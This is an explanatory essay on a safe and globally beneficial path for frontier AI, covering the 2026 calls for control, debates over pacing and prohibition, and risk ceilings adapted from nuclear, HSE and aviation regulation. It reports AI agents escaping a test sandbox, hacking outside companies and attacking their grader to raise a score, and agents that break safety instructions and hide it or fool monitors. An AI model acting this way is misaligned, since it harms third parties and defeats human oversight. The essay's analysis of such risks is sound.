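# Defining a Safe Path for AI Development That Benefits the Whole Planet

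## What people mean by a safe path that benefits everyone

A safe path for AI development is a way of building and releasing AI systems that keeps the risk of serious harm tolerably low while the gains reach people everywhere. The phrase has no agreed definition. Governments, companies and campaigners have made similar promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of these promises address both the danger and who gains.

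The best-known corporate version, and one of the oldest, is in the charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018. The charter states the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Eight years later heads of government were writing in the same vein. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

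1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (checks by outsiders that parties keep their commitments) and convene states when AI systems cross "capability thresholds".

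Twenty-two people signed at launch, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The others were presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The launch list included neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers are based.

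In his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up. At a summit in Barbados in November, he gave member states a year to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Also in November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted on Government.nl by the Dutch government, committed its backers to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

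Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's closest rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies, including his own, must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities.

### Why the calls came in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its tests. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, running programs and using other computers. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills inside a locked environment. The agents reached the open internet and broke into at least two other companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two of them were Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world and gave the incident its name. The agents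 were trying to get a higher score on the test.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). He later said it had forced the company to pause its own model training. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that worked together, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the grader that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but people were alarmed because nobody had asked the agents to attack these companies.

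The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and released it on the day of the Call for Control. The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. Researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to it: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio points out in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that all three had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory.

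The panel draws two lessons from the incident. The first is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. Better security and a slower pace of development would help with that. The second, more serious lesson is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals of their own, so that they knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. More time alone would not solve this problem, because a safeguard designed today may fail once agents can understand it and plan around it. This is why the panel describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat its own uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. That seems the right way to read a single incident that did little damage but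 had a worrying cause.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fortune (2026) noted how unusual this was for such fierce competitors. The statement does not mention the Hugging Face incident. Its signatories worry about the automation of AI research, which the leading companies believe they could be close to achieving. Once AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement, capabilities may advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

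The staff asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They wanted the option to exist but did not call for a slowdown. They attribute the lack of these tools to competitive pressure. Whatever its rivals do, a company that slows down loses ground to them, so each keeps going even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is why so many of the 2026 calls address governments.

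By September Amodei wanted AI development to slow down, whereas before he had wanted only the option to slow it. One reason he gives is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation. The other is that the Hugging Face agents could, in his view, have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable and no better aligned. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, and he gives no calculation for it, but he heads a company that sells these systems and has little obvious reason to exaggerate how badly they might behave.

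When the UN panel's preliminary report appeared in July, Guterres also told governments not to wait, arguing that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less influence governments and people will have over the outcome (UN News, 2026). By then, more than a billion people were using conversational AI every week.

### Build, pace or prohibit

The US government wants to build quickly and compete. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, Altman and Amodei called for international safeguards at the Security Council. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global governance, as AsiaOne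 reported in *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026).

People who argue for developing AI quickly say that delay harms patients and lets less careful developers take the lead. Amodei illustrates the first point with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can bring forward cures for major diseases, each year of delay means that some people will die who could have been saved, though nobody will be able to identify them. On the second point, a country that stops on its own does little to slow the technology and may place it, in Amodei's words, "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument is weak where it assumes that competitors will build adequate safeguards while they race. OpenAI, for example, failed to contain its own test despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

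China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological blocs that force other countries to take sides. He urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt.

Those who want to pace AI development accept that the race is real and try to change its rules. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says explicitly that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan starts with evaluators embedded in the companies, then adds common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. His best argument responds to the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thinks that was mostly true in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter.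 Today's models do show them, so he argues that even one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Pacing works only if rivals join and someone can tell when the safeguards have caught up. OpenAI ran into the second difficulty in November when it proposed shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company did not specify where the first limit should lie. A coordinated slowdown also raises a question of motive, because it suits whoever is ahead. Amodei himself presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

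A third camp would prohibit superintelligence, at least until certain conditions hold. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for this, and its signatories included both the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Trump ally Steve Bannon (Fortune, 2025). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act before there is another warning shot. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, proposes specific laws in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). He wants licences that require companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that a system is safe and controllable. He would also halt recursive self-improvement, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and exclude companies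 from the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

The reasoning behind a ban is that if people lose control of a system more capable than they are, they may not get a second chance, so the developer should have to prove safety first. The panel's doubt about whether today's safeguards will hold against more capable agents strengthens this argument. Aguirre adds that a ban need not mean giving up the benefits, since people can build controllable AI tools for science and medicine without superintelligence. His disagreement with the builders depends partly on how much of the benefit such tools could deliver, which nobody has measured. A ban also needs the United States and China to take part, and the American president has just refused something much milder.

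All three camps promise safety and shared benefit. Trump, too, told the Assembly that his country would keep its lead "safely and responsibly", and Kratsios said he wanted allies and partners to share in the gains. Because every camp makes this promise, judging who is on a safe path requires more exact terms.

### Six terms and a learner driver

An AI *development path* is the sequence of systems that developers build and release over years, together with the rules and safeguards that apply at each stage. It is similar to the way a teenager learns to drive, starting in an empty car park, moving on to busy streets with a parent in the next seat, and later driving alone at night, with rules for each stage. A judgment about one stage does not carry over to the whole path, because an hour of faultless driving in a car park is poor evidence of how the learner will handle a motorway in the rain.

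An *acceptance criterion* is a stated level of risk or benefit that a path must meet before anyone approves it. The parents might require that the chance of a serious crash in the first year be at most one in a thousand, and that the car get their daughter to college on time. An instructor can help them estimate the risk but cannot tell them how much of it to accept. Other road users, who haven't been asked, will also bear part of the risk.

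The parents cannot observe a one-in-a-thousand chance, so they have to look at something they can count, such as the faults she makes in a driving test. Those faults are an *indicator*, something measurable that stands in for a risk or benefit that nobody can measure directly. Indicators can mislead. A learner who has memorised the streets around the test centre will make few faults there but may still be dangerous everywhere else. The same problem arises with AI, as when the Hugging Face agents broke into other companies for the sake of a test score.

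A *threshold* is a value of the indicator that triggers a decision or a new duty. British examiners allow fifteen minor faults, and the sixteenth means failure. A *gate* is a point on the path that one may pass only after showing that stated conditions hold. The full licence is a gate because the daughter may not drive alone without it. A threshold can exist without a gate, as it would if a sixteenth fault led only to a family conversation.

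The *baseline* is the alternative against which a path is compared. For someone deciding whether to drive, the same crash risk looks foolish if she could take a good bus but sensible if she would otherwise get lifts from a reckless friend. Much of the disagreement over AI is about baselines. Advocates of speed compare their path with a world in which someone less scrupulous leads. Amodei compares his with self-improving AI that nobody restrains, and Aguirre compares the present race with a future of useful, controllable tools. Each can be right about the comparison and still have chosen the wrong baseline.

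### What the Call for Control leaves open

The Call for Control is a fair text for testing these terms because it is short, official and more specific than most similar statements. Its vagueness is useful in that leaders as different as those of Denmark and Kazakhstan could sign it within days of a UN summit. A version with numbers in it would probably have had fewer signatories. But the vagueness also makes it hard to check whether a company or country is complying.

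The signatories want evaluators to have enough access to assess risk, but they set no level of risk at which a developer would have to withhold a model. A company could test a system thoroughly, find it dangerous, publish the result and release it anyway, and still meet the first demand as written. The preamble contains a firmer principle, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Even this leaves room for interpretation, because the UN panel defines losing control by whether people can *reliably* direct or stop a system, and reliability comes in degrees. Stopping an agent 99 times in 100 might be good enough for a booking assistant but would be a poor standard for an agent that can attack power grids.

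The signatories come closer to a criterion on benefit. They want action "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", which implies that today's gap is the baseline. The text does not define that gap, and the leaders who spoke about benefit that autumn meant different things by it. The Prime Minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, as Xinhua reported from the November summit, where participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Kratsios offered a share in the benefits of American technology. In a speech that the United Nations published in 2026, Guterres spoke of speed, saying that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most and that AI need not take as long. A country could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The wording also compares only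 countries, so a path that enriched a small elite equally in every country would satisfy it.

The third demand includes "capability thresholds", but the signatories don't specify which capabilities to measure, which indicators to use or what values would count as thresholds. If a system crossed a threshold, the proposed institution would "convene states", which would start a discussion but not trigger any predetermined action.

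The first demand leaves the judging to "qualified evaluators" but does not specify who would qualify or pay them. Under it, companies would also adopt *mandatory* testing, although only a government can make a test mandatory for an unwilling company. The international institution might one day fill that role, but the signatories ask UN members only to explore creating it, and the powers they list for it do not include blocking a release.

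## Choosing how much risk a path may carry

The Call for Control sets no limit on risk, but regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works and airliners set limits decades ago. They had to decide what to count before they could choose a number.

### Which harms to count

Most safety regulators count deaths, which are easy to define and hard to dispute. They often set one limit on the risk to any single person and another on accidents that kill many people at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews such limits across several industries and lists economic damage and societal disruption alongside deaths as harms an AI limit could cover. The paper adds that somebody has to decide where responsibility stops. Under one rule it considers, harm counts only if it comes directly from developing, releasing or using a model. That rule would include a criminal's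 cyberattack with an AI agent but exclude the hardship of workers displaced by AI.

A measure of risk that counts only deaths could miss two of the outcomes people fear most. AI systems could escape human control without killing anyone, at least at first. A small group could also use AI to seize power permanently. Dictatorships have fallen partly because they depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and AI that did those jobs would remove that dependence.

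People could not undo either of these outcomes, or human extinction. Mass unemployment would be very painful, but a government that saw the damage could pay benefits, tax the winners or slow the rollout. Ordinary safety regulation depends on this kind of correction. According to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial risks, the Health and Safety Executive, people tolerate a hazard partly because they expect someone to review it from time to time and tighten the controls. After a permanent loss of control, nobody could make such corrections.

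For this reason, irreversible harms need a separate acceptance criterion, one that a developer cannot meet by pointing to benefits elsewhere. Economic disruption can be weighed against benefits in the usual way. HSE goes further and says society finds some consequences "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that would rule out every path with any chance of extinction, including paths without AI, so a usable criterion has to set a small probability rather than zero.

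### Adding up the years

A development path includes many systems over many years, so the criterion has to cover all of them together. Let p_t be the chance that the irreversible harm happens in year t, given that it has not happened already. People get through that year with probability 1 − p_t. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through every year, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the total risk:

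total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… = 1 − ∏(1 − p_t)

If the risk is a steady 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the total risk is about 9.5%. If the risk instead starts at 1% a year but safety research cuts it by a tenth every year, forever, the yearly risks add up to at most 10%, and compounding them again gives a total risk of about 9.5%.

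| Years elapsed | Total risk, steady 0.1% a year | Total risk, 1% falling by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 9.5% |

The two paths carry the same total risk over a hundred years, but they suit different people. On the falling-risk path, two thirds of that risk comes in the first decade, when the path is six times as dangerous as the steady one. On the steady path, risk keeps accumulating, and after about 700 years catastrophe is more likely than not. Developers therefore have to state how many years a promised risk of "only 0.1% a year" would last, and how high a promised falling risk would start.

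Whether a risk is acceptable should not depend on how it is divided. American regulators of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues recount that the regulators later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which left the overall level about the same. An AI company that assessed cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control separately, and started over with each release, could pass every test while the total risk grew far beyond what the public would have approved.

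### Where regulators got their numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued safety goals for nuclear plants in 1986. According to NRC staff, the recommendations of the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident prompted the work. The goals were that a plant should add almost nothing to the dangers its neighbours already faced. For an average person near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The plant's operation should also add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If ordinary accidents kill about one American in 2,000 each year, the first goal limits a neighbour's risk of a quick death from a reactor accident to about one in 2 million a year. The goals were never a regulation, and they mainly shaped the guidelines that staff used to judge whether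 an existing plant needed new safety equipment.

Britain published its limits after Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended it. In the document that followed in 1988, HSE argued that the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks and of how operators control them. The 2001 version sorts risks into three regions:

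- **Unacceptable:** a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society". Barring exceptional reasons, no benefit can justify it.
- **Tolerable:** the range below those limits. Here operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.
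- **Broadly acceptable:** a yearly risk of death below about 1 in a million.

HSE justifies the bottom figure by comparing it with a person's overall risk of dying. Averaged over a lifetime, the chance of dying in any given year is about 1 in 100, so an extra 1 in a million is tiny. HSE set the upper limits as backstops, with the activities that are hardest to control in mind, and admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the risk to a British construction worker was about 1 in 21,000 a year. In 2025 HSE was reviewing the ALARP guidelines for its inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind these regions.

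Aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight hour is the most famous of these numbers, and people often misread it. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration guide for aircraft manufacturers, traces it to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They started from the accident rate at the time, about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, so they set a limit of one in 10 million for all such faults together. Checking that total directly proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one in a billion.

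The result is a limit on one type of failure in one aircraft design, and the FAA warns that it is not a goal for the accident rate. The limit also comes second to the design rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

These regulators all started from a danger that people already lived with and set limits so that the new technology would add little to it, or at least not exceed it. None worked out the right level of risk from first principles. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few did systematic cost-benefit analysis. Frontier AI has no obvious precedent to copy, because people have long accepted some risk of car crashes and cancer but have never knowingly accepted a yearly chance of human extinction in exchange for better software.

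### Stretching a factory limit to eight billion people

HSE has one criterion for accidents that kill many people, and extending it to AI calls for caution. Under this criterion, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to a large population. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

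The simplest extension holds the expected number of deaths constant, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills fifty people works out to an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Dividing 0.01 by eight billion people gives a limit on the chance of human extinction of about 1 in 800 billion per year.

This figure is far more precise than its basis justifies. HSE cautions that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium, let alone the end of humanity. The straight-line extension is also only one of many options. A more cautious regulator might require an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times as rare, which would lower the limit to less than 1 in 100 billion billion. Regulators disagree widely even about accidents on a scale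 that has already occurred. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

The extended figure of 1 in 800 billion is also stricter than the natural risk of human extinction. An asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If a similar strike today would kill everyone, one such strike in that time implies a natural risk about 12,000 times higher than the extended figure. No developer could show that its systems were that safe, and even a ban on AI would not bring the world's overall risk anywhere near that level.

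HSE also does not treat the original criterion as a hard limit. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major chemical hazards, states that current policy is not to enforce risk reductions where the only concern is the number of people who might die together. The criterion applies to one site at a time, so if Britain had a hundred sites at the limit, it would be tolerating about a 1 in 50 chance each year of a disaster that kills 50 people.

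The limit for individuals is a better guide. An extinction event would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in one is the same as the chance that it happens. Under HSE's standard for the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, whatever the benefits. This is the loosest limit that fits British practice, since it takes no account of future generations or of the difference between one death and eight billion. Even a risk at this limit means 800,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1% chance of extinction over a century. Anyone who considers the limit too strict for AI would have to explain why a developer may expose people to more danger than the owner of a chemical plant may.

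### What AI developers have to declare

Koessler and colleagues found no such ceiling among AI developers in 2024. Sixteen companies had just promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. The three that had published detailed policies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had defined their thresholds by what a model could do. The policies mostly covered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, with little about how likely that harm was.

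Koessler and colleagues proposed using a limit on risk to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk it may impose, for instance how much a model may raise the chance of a successful biological attack. It would then trace the steps from the model to the harm, such as conceiving the attack, obtaining the pathogen, growing it and releasing it, and estimate how much the model's help adds to the risk at each step. The capability threshold is the level of skill at which the estimated risk passes the limit, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. The company would rely on the capability threshold day to day, because testers can measure a model's skill far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. The risk limit would still matter as the reason for setting the threshold at one level instead of another.

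They considered regulators the most legitimate people to choose the number. The European Union has so far let companies choose it. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most advanced models, requires each signatory to describe and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. These must include tiers of risk, an outline of the safeguards each tier requires and a forecast of when the company's models will reach the next tier. Before putting a model on the market, the company must compare the model's risks with these criteria and, if the risks are unacceptable, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it must also quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in its tests and for the chance that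 someone gets round its safeguards.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance. This constrains them because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find the result acceptable, and a criterion written beforehand makes that harder. Anyone reading a company's risk report should therefore look for the criterion and the date the company adopted it, since a criterion that first appears alongside the test results did not constrain the company's decision.

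Self-chosen limits also don't cap the total risk from all companies, and no single company can fix that. The chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. If fifteen each adopted a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk could reach about 1 in 670 a year. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if each company counts only the risk it adds to what competitors will do anyway, each can justify behaving recklessly because the others will.

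The best-known surveys measure how large people believe the risk from AI is, not how much of it they would accept, so they can't settle what limit the public would set. In 2023 researchers asked AI specialists for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. It also put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, but people who attend such an event are hardly typical of the public.

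The survey's estimates don't show whether respondents find the risk acceptable. One person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may find it outrageous, while another may think it worth running for the sake of a cure for cancer. But the estimates do give a sense of scale. Spread evenly over fifty years, 5% is about 0.1% a year, ten times the loosest ceiling derived from British practice. If the median specialist is even roughly right, the present path far exceeds that ceiling.

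### Sharing a ceiling among releases

A global risk ceiling is of little use to an engineer deciding about one model. Suppose governments agree on a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year and developers release 20 frontier systems that year. The obvious method is to split the ceiling equally, as Concorde's certifiers did, which allows each system a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risk estimates for all 20 systems are correct, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe cannot exceed the ceiling, whether or not the failures are connected.

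Treating related failures as independent can make a risk estimate too low. A developer might reach 1 in 200,000 by multiplying a 1 in 500 chance that the model attempts something catastrophic by a 1 in 400 chance that the monitoring misses it. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. But a model clever enough to attempt a takeover may also be clever enough to fool its monitor. The UN's scientific panel feared something similar. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single cause defeats both protections, the system's risk rises to about 1 in 9,500, which is 21 times its allowance.

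The effect on the total depends on how far the 20 systems share the cause. If it strikes each system separately, the yearly risk for the world is about 1 in 480. If all 20 have the same weakness, perhaps because their developers copied one training method, the cause strikes all of them or none, and the total is about 1 in 5,000. A shared weakness therefore makes disaster less likely but more severe, because all 20 systems would fail at once and nobody would have a trustworthy one to help contain the others.

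The Federal Aviation Administration treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Its analysts look for anything that could disable both a system and its safeguard, including mistakes in the design or requirements. AI developers could adopt the same burden of proof and count two layers of protection as independent only after showing that one deceptive model or one flawed test could not defeat both.

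An equal split also requires knowing how many releases there will be. At 40 releases a year, the same allowance per release adds up to twice the ceiling, so whoever administers the ceiling would have to hold some of it in reserve. They would also have to count older systems that remain in use.

### When nobody can measure the risk

An obvious objection to these calculations is that their inputs are guesses. There is little accident data for frontier AI, researchers understand poorly why models fail, and the worst events may be ones that nobody has imagined. Koessler and colleagues call this the key argument against risk thresholds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) shows how far expert estimates diverge. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, considers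 it effectively zero. The same survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. The disagreement may therefore shrink as people learn more, but it is unlikely to vanish, and a developer who needs a low estimate can find a qualified person to provide one.

This is a good reason not to let a single estimate decide whether a model goes on sale, but a weaker reason to set no limit on risk. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk even if nobody writes it down, and leaving it unwritten mainly lets the company avoid defending it.

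Regulators in other fields have long dealt with risks they could not quantify. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify mistakes by flight crews. It has also been unable to define scenarios for testing evacuation equipment against its probability rules, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation. For this equipment, it requires particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. Where critical data are missing, it wants extra caution built into the analysis or the design. The EU's code includes a similar precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

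For AI, this suggests using the ceiling to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and asking developers for evidence about the safeguards as well as a probability. They can present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe enough for a given use. No run of accident-free months could directly demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 200,000. The harder the risk is to measure, the further below the ceiling the best estimate should be, because a mistake about an irreversible harm cannot be corrected once the harm has happened.

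Precision also matters less when the median specialist's estimate is ten times the ceiling, because the risk is too high whether the true figure is five times the ceiling or twenty. The uncertainty could change the decision only if credible estimates fell on both sides of the ceiling. At present they do if LeCun is right and most of his colleagues are wrong, but a developer who relies on his view should have to show why he is right.

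### The cost of waiting

A strict ceiling on risk would delay AI, and delay also harms people. Dario Amodei has illustrated this with his father's death, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), develops the argument most fully. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and old age. Bostrom argues that if superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, building it would be like a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He thinks the common comparison to Russian roulette is wrong because it leaves out the deaths that would happen without superintelligence.

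In his first calculation, he assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would have 1,400, because everyone would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, average life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. This cut-off depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the cut-off would be 33%.

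Launching now or never is a false choice, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the basic version of his model, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), m₁ the rate after a success (1 in 1,400) and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the formula gives about 19%. The logic is easiest to see near that point. A year's delay would lower a 20% risk by two percentage points, but in the model one person in 40 dies during the year, which cancels the gain. If research halved the risk every year, it would pay to wait until the risk was about 3%.

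Even the lower figure is hundreds of times the ceiling of 1 in 10,000. An earlier model, in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), gave a similar result. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would gamble more.

One of Bostrom's inputs overstates the case against waiting. The formula uses a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people are not old, so fewer people die during a short delay than the formula assumes. At 0.8%, and with research again cutting the risk by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 6%, a third of the original answer.

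Bostrom's assumptions about value matter even more. He counts only people alive now and leaves the claims of future generations for later work. If those generations also count, extinction would destroy vastly more than the present population's remaining years, while a decade's delay would do future generations little harm. He also concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he allows for this reluctance, the best launch date moves later, though not dramatically.

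The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient chooses the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, most of whom had never agreed to it. This is why HSE has a limit that no benefit can override. It would not let a factory impose a 6% risk of death on a town, even if the average resident would benefit overall.

On the forum LessWrong, one critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that people would quote the paper to justify acceleration, even though its calculation sets aside "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he was examining one element of a complicated question and would not necessarily endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI. He calls that position abhorrent in present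 circumstances, even though at 58 he is older than most of the world's population and so belongs to the group that would prefer faster development under Bostrom's model.

Bostrom's advice is milder than his 97% figure suggests. He favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system and each month of work improves safety the most. He recommends no particular policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could drive development underground or into the military, or let computing power build up, making progress explosive once the pause ends. These are reasons to design and time a slowdown carefully, but they do not show that a developer may go ahead at a risk of several percent.

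The model also gives a reason to wait, which its critics rarely use. If medicine improved greatly without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the delay. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, after which it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years. His reasoning therefore strengthens Anthony Aguirre's case for controllable scientific tools, because the more such tools can cure, the less risk anyone has to accept to cure the rest.

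All these figures are averages that assume everyone would receive the cures. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and by the simple calculation, any risk up to 77% would still be acceptable. The other nine would risk dying early because of the launch and gain no extra years.

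## Testing whether everyone benefits

An average can rise while most people gain nothing, so a promise to benefit everyone needs its own acceptance criterion. That criterion has to cover both the size of the gains and how they are distributed.

The owners of a technology have a good deal of control over who benefits from it. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, use these two cases to introduce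 the claim that everyone has a moral right to benefit materially from advanced technology. By material benefits they mean goods or services that a person actually receives, so a free AI tutor does not benefit a child who has no electricity.

They offer five arguments:

1. People have rights to basics such as food, health care and education, so whoever controls a technology that could provide these owes them help.
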